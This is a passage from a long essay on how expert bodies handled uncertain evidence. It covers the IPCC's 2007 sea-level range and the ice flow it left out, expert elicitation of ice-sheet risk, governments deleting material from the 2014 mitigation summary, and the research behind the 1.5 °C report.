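The minority was therefore partly right. The 1980 board was right that the evidence did not justify telling healthy people to eat less fat of every kind, and probably right about the limit on dietary cholesterol. Ahrens was right that a drug trial could not show what a diet would do, but the harm he feared from low cholesterol did not appear when drugs lowered it much further. George Mann, a nutrition researcher who had dismissed the whole link between diet and heart disease in the 1970s, was wrong to deny that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol. Ahrens and Oliver spoke at the conference and published in a leading journal, so "suppressed" is too strong a word for these critics. But the panel left their objections out of its statement, so its readers could not learn that two prominent opponents of the advice for everyone supported lowering cholesterol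 in people at high risk.

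## Sea-level rise in the 2007 climate assessment

Whereas the cholesterol panel gave advice that went beyond its evidence, the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, was criticized for leaving too much out. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, but that range excluded most of the effect of faster-flowing ice sheets because the IPCC did not know how to calculate it. The text beside the numbers explained the omission, and scientists have argued ever since about whether that was enough.

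### How the authors arrived at the range

The 2007 assessment projected that average sea level would be 18 to 59 cm higher in 2090–2099 than in 1980–1999. It used six scenarios of future emissions and gave the middle 90 per cent of the model results for each. The 18 cm figure is the low end for the scenario with the least warming, and the 59 cm figure is the high end for the scenario with the most. The table breaks down the warmest scenario, with ranges from the IPCC (2007) chapter and central estimates from *The IPCC sea level numbers* by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2007).

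| Contribution in the warmest scenario | Central estimate (cm) | Range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Sea water expands as it warms | 28 | 17 to 41 |
| Glaciers and small ice caps melt | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Snowfall and melting on the two big ice sheets | −3 | Greenland 2 to 12, Antarctica −14 to −3 |
| Ice flows into the sea at the extra rate of 1993–2003 | 3 | 0 to 7 |
| Total | 40 | 26 to 59 |

The contribution from ice sheets was difficult to project. An ice sheet loses ice by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea, where it breaks up into icebergs. In the years before the report, glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up in ways models could not reproduce. In 2002, for example, much of the floating Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks. The glaciers behind it then accelerated, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Some experts thought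 such changes were temporary, while others feared they were the start of much larger changes.

The 2007 assessment attributed part of the recent ice loss to faster ice flow and assumed that this part would continue unchanged. It also calculated two alternatives. If the extra flow died away, the sea would rise 2 cm less. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher, depending on the scenario. The assessment could not say how likely any of the three cases was, so it left the extra 10 to 20 cm out of the total and reported it in the accompanying text.

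*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, lists three other options the assessment's writers had. The writers could have used the ice-sheet models with a warning, published several rough estimates side by side, or called their range a probable lower bound. They considered publishing rough estimates but decided against it, partly because the research was so new that it had not yet gone through peer review.

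### What the range alone conveyed

The previous assessment, in 2001, had given an upper limit of 88 cm. A coastal planner who compared only the two upper limits would have concluded that the danger had shrunk by a third, and that a sea wall built for a 60 cm rise would be safe until the end of the century. Many newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its projection.

Rahmstorf showed that almost all the difference came from changes in the calculation. The old limit of 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and was 70 cm without it. Ending in 2095 instead of 2100 lowered it to 65 cm. Using the middle 90 per cent of results instead of 95 per cent removed another 3 cm, which left 62 cm to compare with the new 59 cm. The expected rise had hardly changed, and scientists had become less certain about the ice.

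The new range also left out the extra carbon that soils and oceans would release as they warmed, which Rahmstorf thought could add roughly 15 cm to its upper end. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the observed rate was 1.8 mm. He concluded that planners could not rule out a rise of more than a metre.

Rahmstorf was in the German delegation when governments met in Paris to approve the summary for policymakers. The delegation proposed removing the ice-flow term from the table so that readers would know exactly what the numbers covered. No other delegation supported this, and the authors objected, among other things, that they could not recalculate the figures quickly. The German delegation also tried and failed to have the summary state that the models underestimated past sea-level rise.

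### "The Limits of Consensus" and the reply

In September 2007, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that this was a general weakness of the IPCC's method. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He and his colleagues accepted that consensus had been valuable when governments still doubted that people were changing the climate, but said that governments, once convinced, had more need to know about the extreme possibilities that a search for agreement tends to leave out. Policymakers focus on the numbers in a summary, and few read the chapters that explain the limitations.

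The passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* focus on West Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The 2001 summary gave a figure for what it might add in later centuries, but the 2007 summary did not mention it by name. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared this with earlier research on the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists based their projections of ozone loss on reactions between gases. Most discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles until the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985 and those reactions turned out to explain it. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested adding expert elicitation, letting small, perhaps competing, teams write short reports on special risks, and holding full assessments no more than once a decade.

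Solomon, Alley and colleagues, five scientists who had led or written parts of the working group's report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They accused the critics of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk. Their main point, as summarised in Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, was that the assessment had openly said there was no consensus on how much the fast ice processes could add to sea-level rise.

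The reply was right about the text. The table heading in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text beside the table gave the extra 10 to 20 cm and added that "larger values cannot be excluded". Anyone who read the whole passage would have learned that the experts did not agree, so the disagreement was not masked. But people did use the number in the way the critics described. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), a reporter for IEEE Spectrum, that the political writer Bjørn Lomborg was quoting the range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal, and that officials treated the range as complete.

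The critics' explanation, that the drive for consensus caused the omission, has weaker support. Oppenheimer himself helped to test it in *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which drew on interviews with people who had worked on the assessment. None of them mentioned pressure to agree. New observations had undermined the old view that West Antarctica would stay stable this century, and the way the IPCC had organised its chapters and writing teams made that view harder to replace. Still, disagreement did not force the authors to leave a gap. They had published a wide range of values for climate sensitivity, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise.

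The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, also found no misconduct. She would have published every plausible scenario with a rough judgement of its likelihood. Richard Alley, who signed the reply, had explained why the authors resisted this. Many people wanted them to extrapolate from the recent acceleration, he said, but "we dug our heels in" because they did not know enough. Soon after the report appeared, a Greenland glacier slowed down after having sped up, which made projecting from a few years of data look risky.

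### Reticence and "least drama"

James Hansen, then head of a NASA climate institute, thought scientists were holding back. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), he describes a court case in which a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in private. He recalls that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after it published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels. In his experience, scientists who played down the danger found it easier to get grants.

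Hansen admitted that he could not prove any of this, and his own illustration shows why others preferred caution. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and double that amount every ten years. After nine decades the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256, or 511 cm. Almost all of it comes from the last few decades, so the total depends on a doubling time that he could not verify. He thought reticence was acceptable in the IPCC, but he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate report on the danger in plain language.

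Brysse and colleagues examined whether such caution had a consistent direction. They reviewed existing comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations and drew on interviews from 2008 to 2011 with scientists who had studied or assessed ozone and West Antarctica. The 2001 assessment had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured a rise of 3.3 mm a year for 1993–2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than expected, while temperatures mostly matched the projections. Brysse and colleagues called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms under which scientists require more evidence for a surprising or frightening conclusion than for a reassuring one.

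Scientists do not always err on the side of caution. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly mild, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. Brysse and colleagues use the episode to show how scientists learn to be cautious, but it is also an example of scientists giving a dramatic warning.

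The best-known counter-example, which they do not discuss, comes from the same 2007 assessment. A chapter in the volume on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the claim was poorly substantiated. The error shows that an alarming claim could get through the IPCC's review. But it was in a badly sourced passage deep in a long volume, whereas the scientists who produced the sea-level range had discussed their omission at length.

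Later measurements support Brysse and colleagues on sea level. The 2007 assessment's central estimate for a middling scenario was a rise of 3.8 mm a year in the 2090s. *Twenty-first century sea-level rise could exceed IPCC projections for strong-warming futures* (Siegert, Alley and colleagues, 2020) puts the rate early in this century at about 3.2 mm a year, increasing by about 0.8 mm a year each decade. At that pace, the rate would pass 3.8 mm a year in less than ten years, although natural variation can shift the rate for a single decade by about 1 mm a year.

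An underestimate does not prove reticence, because a model that leaves out a process will give too low an answer even if its users are not afraid of sounding dramatic. To tell reticence from an incomplete model, researchers would need to know what the authors privately expected before they wrote. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses were often worse than what the IPCC published. His comment is suggestive, but it is one scientist's impression of his colleagues.

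### Asking experts one at a time

Expert elicitation provides such private estimates. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall of the University of Bristol used it in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013). For each quantity, each expert gave a middle value, a low value that the truth had a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

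The organisers gave some experts' judgments more weight than others', so the results are not a poll of the field. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) explain in *A commentary on how to interpret expert judgment assessments* that each expert also answered questions from the field whose answers the organisers already knew. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about nine in ten of the true answers should fall inside them. The organisers weighted each expert by multiplying a score for this kind of accuracy by a score for how informative the ranges were, and ignored experts whose accuracy fell below a threshold.

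Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, with separate estimates for 2 °C and 5 °C of warming. The table compares the ice sheets' contributions, leaving out glaciers and the expansion of sea water.

| Source | Conditions | Middle estimate (cm) | Upper tail (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2007) | Warmest scenario, 2090s | About 0 | No overall figure; 17 more if flow increases with warming |
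| Bamber and Aspinall (2013) | By 2100 | 29 | 84 |
| Bamber and colleagues (2019) | By 2100, 2 °C of warming | 26 | 81 |
| Bamber and colleagues (2019) | By 2100, 5 °C of warming | 51 | 178 |

In the two elicitations, the upper tail is the value with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded. At that level, with 5 °C of warming, the ice sheets alone would add three times the IPCC's upper figure of 59 cm. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider a total rise of more than 2 metres. But the experts gave little support to Hansen's 5 metres this century, which is far above their upper tail.

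The method used to combine experts' answers matters most for the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Two other researchers had reanalysed the 2013 answers by, in effect, averaging the experts' percentiles. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke objected that this gives a low probability to any outcome that one expert considers very unlikely, whatever the others think. If one expert gives an outcome a weight of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the combined weight is about 0.02, not 0.5. A similar veto held the river town's engineers to 3 metres. In 18 of 33 elicitations that could be checked against known answers, the averaged percentiles failed a standard test of accuracy.

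*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that good scores on questions with known answers may not carry over to an event nobody has seen, and that experts tend to be overconfident. If the ice experts were overconfident, their ranges were too narrow and the real upper tail is longer. Treating the ice sheets' processes as independent can also hide risk, because several of them may worsen at the same time. Allowing for this dependence raised the 2019 estimates by about 15 per cent, and *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reworks the exercise to model such links more fully.

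### The high case in 2021 and since

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC projected a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 for very high emissions, a range entirely above the 2007 range. In the same paragraph of the summary for policymakers, it said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150. It also showed this low-likelihood, high-impact case as a separate line on the graph of projections. The high case drew on the 2019 elicitation and on a model in which ice cliffs collapse. "Likely" in IPCC reports means a probability of at least 66 per cent, which leaves up to a one in three chance that the actual rise will fall outside the range. Aspinall had warned in a University of Bristol news release that focusing only on the likely range, as the 2013 assessment did, could mislead people about the risk.

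The wording is still in dispute. Siegert and colleagues, including Alley, who had defended the 2007 omission, argued in 2020 that a rise above the IPCC's likely range for strong warming was far more probable than one below it. Rob DeConto, who helped develop the ice-cliff model, explained to Drollette (2024), in *Figuring out the most realistic projections for sea-level rise*, why "low-likelihood" may be the wrong name. The label suggests that somebody has worked out a probability, but nobody can do so with confidence.

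Projections of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise depend heavily on whether tall ice cliffs collapse. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches deeper ground, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. Under the ice-cliff hypothesis, the loss of a floating shelf may also leave a cliff too tall to support its own weight, and each collapse may expose another. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet Model* lists studies without this process whose middle estimates for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 were between 2 and 12 cm. DeConto's 2016 model, which included it, gave averages of 64 and 105 cm, depending on the sea level assumed for a warm period millions of years ago.

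Research from 2025 has made the most extreme outcome somewhat less plausible for the near future but has not ruled it out. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025) reports that a large West Antarctic ice shelf lasted through a warm period more than 115,000 years ago. Ideas about how much ice disappeared in that period had partly motivated the ice-cliff projections. Even with very high emissions, most models project a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2200, while the ice-cliff model projects 5 metres. For warming held to 1.5 °C, *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025) cites a middle estimate of 8 cm from Antarctica by 2100 and 1.03 metres by 2300.

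The long-term danger looks no smaller. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2025) projects that, with very high emissions, Antarctica will add between 0.73 and 5.95 metres to sea level by 2300. *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (2026) notes that Antarctica probably added several metres in past periods that were only about 1 to 3 °C warmer than today. Some researchers now plan for the high case without giving it a probability. *Quantifying UK coastal flood exposure under future sea-level rise to 2300* (2026) uses three storylines that span the IPCC's likely projections and two in which the ice sheets become unstable. Across these storylines, the global rise by 2300 ranges from less than 1 metre to more than 16.

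### Whether the gap prompted research

Some of the research on ice sheets would have happened without the 2007 report. Satellites had already shown that the ice was changing, and glaciologists had the break-up of Larsen B to explain. According to Brysse and colleagues, researchers were already developing rough methods for estimating the missing contribution when the report appeared, and some had shared early results with its authors.

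Other work responded directly to the 2007 assessment. Bamber and Aspinall opened their 2013 paper with the gap in the assessment and presented their elicitation as a way to address it. The European Union's ice2sea programme, which ran from 2009 to 2013, gave the IPCC's inability to assess the ice sheets as a reason for its work. But European funders might have paid for similar research anyway, given the satellite observations.

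The IPCC's refusal to set an upper bound probably helped these researchers make their case, because they could quote its admission that it knew too little to do so. If the IPCC had instead raised the top of the range from 59 to 76 cm, coastal planners would have had a somewhat safer figure, but a funder might have thought the question was under control.

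## Government approval of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary for policymakers of Working Group III's report on ways to limit climate change. They removed graphs and paragraphs that the IPCC's authors had agreed on and wanted to keep. In the 2007 sea-level projections, by contrast, the scientists themselves had left out faster ice flow because their models could not handle it. Two of the 2014 authors, the philosopher John Broome and the economist Robert Stavins, published accounts of the Berlin session within weeks.

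### How governments approve a summary

A group of the report's authors writes the draft. *A philosopher at the IPCC* (Broome, 2014) says they spent eight months condensing 2,000 pages into a summary of about 30 pages and a longer technical summary. Governments send written comments on the draft, and the authors revise it before the session.

At the session, the draft appears on a screen one sentence at a time. Delegates propose amendments, and the authors check whether the full report supports them. The chair approves a sentence only when the report supports it and no delegation still objects. In Berlin, delegations from 107 countries had five days to approve the text. Near midnight on the fourth day, with three-quarters of the text still unapproved, they spent several minutes changing "peaking in the first half of the century" to "peaking before 2050".

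If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they talk it over informally in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal meeting in another room led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, governments can note the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the passage. *Governmental Approval* notes that they usually prefer the minutes because they do not like being named in a summary.

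These rules protect authors much better against false additions than against deletions. Authors can refuse a sentence that the report does not support, but a single determined government can keep a supported sentence out. Broome writes that the authors had approved everything in the Berlin summary, but that it did not give the complete picture as they saw it.

Governments need only accept the full report, and the session leaves it almost unchanged, though Broome and Stavins both describe it as untouched. Authors then adjust the chapters to match the summary, and the IPCC's *Final Draft Trickleback Document WGIII AR5* lists these changes. One corrects carbon dioxide's share of emissions from 80 to 78 per cent and describes its sources more precisely. The graphs that governments deleted from the summary stayed in the full report.

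### Graphs of rich and poor countries

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft that sorted countries into four income groups. The draft included two graphs that are not in the approved summary. One showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, rose steeply between 2000 and 2010 and almost caught up with those of high-income countries. This rise helped to explain why global emissions grew by 2.2 per cent a year in that decade, compared with 1.3 per cent a year over the previous three decades. The other graph showed emissions per person, with a median of 13 tonnes in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones.

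The UN climate negotiations divided countries into two groups, developed and developing, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets only for developed countries. Governments were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris in 2015. Bolivia's chief delegate told the Associated Press that the four income groups were "the first step for developed countries of avoiding responsibilities" (Ritter, 2014, *Climate panel says emissions rising, avoids blame*).

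Saudi Arabia, which led the objectors, also made a methodological argument, described in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014). It argued that comparing income groups' emissions can mislead because income and emissions tend to rise together and some countries move from one group to another. The argument has some merit. If researchers put a fast-growing country in the group it had reached by the end of the decade, that group's emissions will seem to rise sharply partly because of how they chose its members. But the growth in those countries' emissions was real, and a note under the graph could have explained the problem.

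On the last night, the authors asked for at least a reference to the graphs in the full report. According to Broome, Saudi Arabia refused and demanded the removal of every reference to passages that mentioned income groups. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection to the deletion and listing the missing graphs. After the delegates huddled at 4.15 in the morning, Brazil suggested noting in the full report that income groups were scientifically relevant but not necessarily relevant to policy. None of these compromises succeeded, and Saudi Arabia got everything it had asked for.

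The minutes of the session, published by the IPCC (2014), list thirteen delegations, including Saudi Arabia, India and Bolivia, that had reservations about the income groups. China and Brazil are not on the list, although an author from Brazil told Ritter that both had opposed the graphs. The minutes therefore record the dispute but do not name everyone involved, and someone who read only the summary would not know about it.

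The deletion also weakened the objectors' own case, because the second deleted graph had shown how unequal emissions per person were. Shreekant Gupta, an author from the University of Delhi, complained that the report focused unfairly on rising emissions in the developing world and that its summary did not mention this inequality (Gupta (2014), in *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*).

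### Two hours on international cooperation

Stavins, of Harvard, was one of two authors with primary responsibility for the summary's section on international cooperation. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014) made public his letter to the working group's three co-chairs describing what happened to the section. Delegates reached it at about 10 p.m. on the last scheduled day and would not discuss it in the full session. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group removed almost 75 per cent of the text, sometimes because only one or two countries wanted the cut, and the full session approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

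Stavins attached both versions to his letter:

| Subject | Authors' draft, 7 April | Approved text, 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Limited effect on global emissions, because some countries did not ratify it, some missed their commitments, and it covered only part of the world economy | It "offers lessons" on participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness |
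| Carbon credits from projects in developing countries | Mixed environmental results, with doubts about whether the projects would have happened anyway | No assessment |
| UN negotiations since 2007 | What countries pledged at Cancún in 2010 and agreed at Durban in 2011, and what they left open | They have led to more institutions and arrangements |
| Regional schemes | Little effect so far, except where integration is deep, as in the European Union | Little effect so far |
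| Fairness and other principles for sharing the effort | A paragraph on the principles and how they can conflict | Deleted |

The draft labelled its judgement of the Kyoto Protocol "medium evidence, low agreement". Researchers disagreed about the treaty, so the governments had not suppressed a settled finding. But the label stayed in the edited text, where it follows the statement that the protocol offers lessons, which hardly anyone would dispute. Readers can no longer tell what the experts disagree about.

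Several delegates in the contact group said they were negotiators in the UN climate talks. Stavins thought asking them to approve an assessment of their own negotiations created "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the procedure, not the delegates. He later objected in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that some of the press had presented his criticism of one section as an attack on the whole panel.

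The section on ethics fared better. Broome and his colleagues spent three and a half days negotiating one page with delegates from dozens of countries, several of whom sent photographs of the text to their governments. One delegate warned them that his delegation was close to deleting the section. Broome and his colleagues replied that they would then no longer be authors and could say what they liked to the press. This seemed to calm the delegates, and a few paragraphs survived, though Broome thought they had been "mauled".

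He suspects that the authors might have saved the income graphs too if they had jointly threatened to withdraw their names. But by 4.30 in the morning they were scattered around the hall, some half asleep. Time and organisation clearly helped the ethics section, but that section also mattered less to the Paris negotiations than the graphs or the verdict on Kyoto.

### Eight summaries compared

To find out whether Berlin was typical, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight had grown, by between 17 and 53 per cent. The Berlin summary grew by 27 per cent even though it lost three graphs outright and ten panels in all. Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest,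 but some of them shrank or disappeared:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term variability and the apparent pause in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon dioxide emitted over time (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Economic cost of climate change (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Approaches to cutting emissions, including ethics (Berlin) | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation (Berlin) | 677 | 233 |
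| Box on dangerous climate change (2014 synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

The fall from 677 to 233 words is 66 per cent, somewhat less than Stavins's figure, perhaps because he started from a later draft.

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The authors had made about two-thirds of them before the session in response to written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. During the session, more of the changes added examples or aimed to make the summary more relevant to policy. Four of the eight summaries became easier to read by a standard measure based on word and sentence length, and most of the eight connected their ideas more clearly.

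This is good evidence against the idea that approval usually means cutting. It is much weaker evidence about dilution, because a text can become both longer and vaguer. The Berlin summary grew, but Broome says it became vaguer in many places. None of the study's eleven categories covered wording softened to suit a government, so the researchers would probably have counted such a change as "balance", "emphasis" or "policy relevance". They were also judging a process they had helped to run. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they classified, and he called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively*. In a better test, independent readers would see the draft and final versions of each sentence in random order and choose the one that made the more definite claim.

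### The case for letting governments approve

The co-chairs replied to Stavins eleven days after his letter, in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the approved text. They thought it recorded what governments could agree on for now, although scientists would have liked the agreement to go further.

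The journal *Science* published three articles by Berlin authors that July. Pidcock (2014) reports in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* that David Victor and two colleagues objected that a few countries could block findings many scientists had agreed on over years of review. Three other authors, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), defended approval in *Political implications of data presentation* because it gives the summary a weight that ordinary technical reports lack. They thought scientists and governments should talk more, and earlier, about the political meaning of the data. Victor doubted that this would help. He told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had given any hint of the fight over the graphs.

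Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, wrote the third article with Jan Minx, who ran the working group's support staff. They compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators, and wanted future reports to examine past climate policies openly from several political viewpoints. Edenhofer warned in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that the panel would otherwise risk becoming less relevant to policy.

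The defenders are right that the authors can keep falsehoods out. Neither Broome nor Stavins says that governments forced an untrue sentence into the Berlin summary. Governments that oppose a true statement do not always get it removed, either. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had heard that some governments would resist and had prepared for it. The passage stayed in, and was reportedly the last that governments approved.

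It is less clear that approval commits governments to the findings. The United States approved the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report, as *Governmental Approval* recounts. Approval also does little to inform politicians who did not take part in it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports that British members of parliament did not realise how soon global emissions would have to peak, although governments had approved a statement about this in 2022.

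Findings can also put pressure on governments that have not approved them line by line. The 2007 assessment gave a range of 25 to 40 per cent for the cuts developed countries would need to make by 2020. According to Climate Home News' *UN report removes carbon targets for rich versus poor countries*, that range became very important before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, where emerging economies used it to argue that rich countries' pledges were too small. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on it when it upheld an order for the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent. Yet the range came from a chapter and the technical summary, which governments had accepted without approving the wording line by line. Their general endorsement of the report may have been enough to give the range authority.

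### Disputes since 2021

During the pandemic, governments approved summaries online, which took two weeks instead of one. The 2022 session on cutting emissions still overran by about two days, as did the 2023 session on the synthesis report, which the IPCC held in person. Governments' comments on drafts of the 2022 report were leaked in October 2021. In them, Saudi Arabia asked the authors to remove phrases about the need for urgent action, and Brazil and Argentina disputed passages about eating less meat. The authors could reject such requests in the chapters but had to find wording for the summary that everyone would accept. The summary refers to "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" and mentions plant-based food only in a footnote.

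In the same summary, however, governments approved a graph of emissions from ten regions, both per person and added up since 1850. Much of the information missing from the Berlin summary therefore appeared eight years later, but by region. Saudi Arabia had described grouping by region as the IPCC's normal practice in 2014. By the time of the later summary, every country was expected to make a pledge under the Paris Agreement, so the graph probably threatened fewer negotiating positions.

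Governments also shape a report before anyone writes it, by approving its outline. *Governmental Approval* notes that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage. In early 2025, governments met in Hangzhou, China, and agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment's three main reports. The United States did not attend, and in January 2026 its government announced that it was leaving the panel.

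The panel has found it harder to agree on when those three reports should appear than on their outlines. In Berlin, delegates deleted a graph they could not agree on and finished the summary. The panel cannot leave the dates out of a timetable, so under the same consensus rule it still has no timetable after six attempts.

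## The 1.5 °C report, carbon removal and the climate research agenda

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line after the research is finished, but in December 2015 they influenced the research itself. The Paris Agreement committed countries to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The conference that adopted the agreement also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on the emissions compatible with it. But the IPCC had little to review, because few studies had compared the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming.

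### Research to a deadline

Small island states and campaign groups were the first to demand the 1.5 °C limit. From 2013 to 2015, government negotiators questioned IPCC scientists about it in a series of UN meetings. The scientists mostly replied that they knew too little to compare 1.5 °C with 2 °C, according to *Reports* (2022), a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Livingston (2018), in *Climate Science for Policy?*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with IPCC authors, adds that many also doubted whether anyone needed the comparison. The request from Paris surprised the scientists.

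The IPCC accepted the invitation in April 2016. It then issued a series of calls for new studies to include in the report, with a cut-off date in May 2018. According to an article in The Conversation, researchers had never carried out so many independent studies at such short notice. Kristie Ebi, one of the report's authors, told Physics World (*The IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5 °C*) that scientists had usually asked how warm the world would be by a certain year, but the agreement had made them ask what it would be like at a certain temperature.

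A team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany simulated a hundred possible futures with a single climate model. It found that holding warming to 1.5 °C would avoid only about 10 per cent of the warmest European summers expected at 2 °C, though these would be the most dangerous. Another team estimated in May 2018 that keeping to the lower limit would save the world $20 trillion. The report, published in October 2018, described clear differences between the two limits. Coral reefs, for example, would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 per cent at 2 °C.

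Some of the research already existed. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a modelling centre in Austria, says in an impact sheet (IIASA, 2021) that it had mapped ways to limit warming to 1.5 °C before the Paris conference and that the report drew heavily on its work. Joeri Rogelj, a modeller there, coordinated one of the report's chapters. Livingston notes that well-established research groups can encourage the work they expect the next assessment to need. There is good reason to appoint researchers with this experience, but doing so meant that some authors were assessing a literature that they and their colleagues had largely written.

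The calls and the deadline tie particular studies to this report, so they are good evidence of its influence. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen) accordingly treats the IPCC as an organiser of research as well as a reviewer of it. But the IPCC could not fill every gap in two years. Reviewers of the drafts still found the literature thin, which limited the technological routes to 1.5 °C that the report could describe. According to the science historian Hélène Guillemot, quoted in CICERO's *Introducing 1.5*, many researchers also found it problematic to work on the target at all. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes climate science and climate politics as having become codependent.

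### Why the models chose carbon removal

Most scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C or 2 °C come from integrated assessment models. These computer models combine a simplified economy, energy system and climate to calculate a cheap way to meet a given limit. Many of their solutions depend on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, power stations burn them, and equipment captures the gas and pumps it underground. If every step works, the process supplies energy and leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than before.

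Anderson and Peters (2016) explain in *Science* how the models arrive at this answer. A temperature limit translates roughly into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. For a likely chance of staying below 2 °C, the budget from 2016 was between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes, which would last 15 to 30 years at the emission rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year. If a model includes carbon dioxide removal, its emissions can exceed the budget as long as the excess is removed later.

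Whether overspending is cheaper depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which the model reduces a cost for each year that it lies in the future. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $80, while removing a tonne in 60 years' time will cost $300. (Both prices are only for illustration.) The model divides the $300 by (1 + discount rate)⁶⁰ and compares the result with $80:

| Discount rate | Value today of $300 spent in 60 years | The model's choice |
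|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $165 | Cut emissions now |
| 3 per cent | $51 | Remove carbon later |
| 5 per cent | $16 | Remove carbon later |

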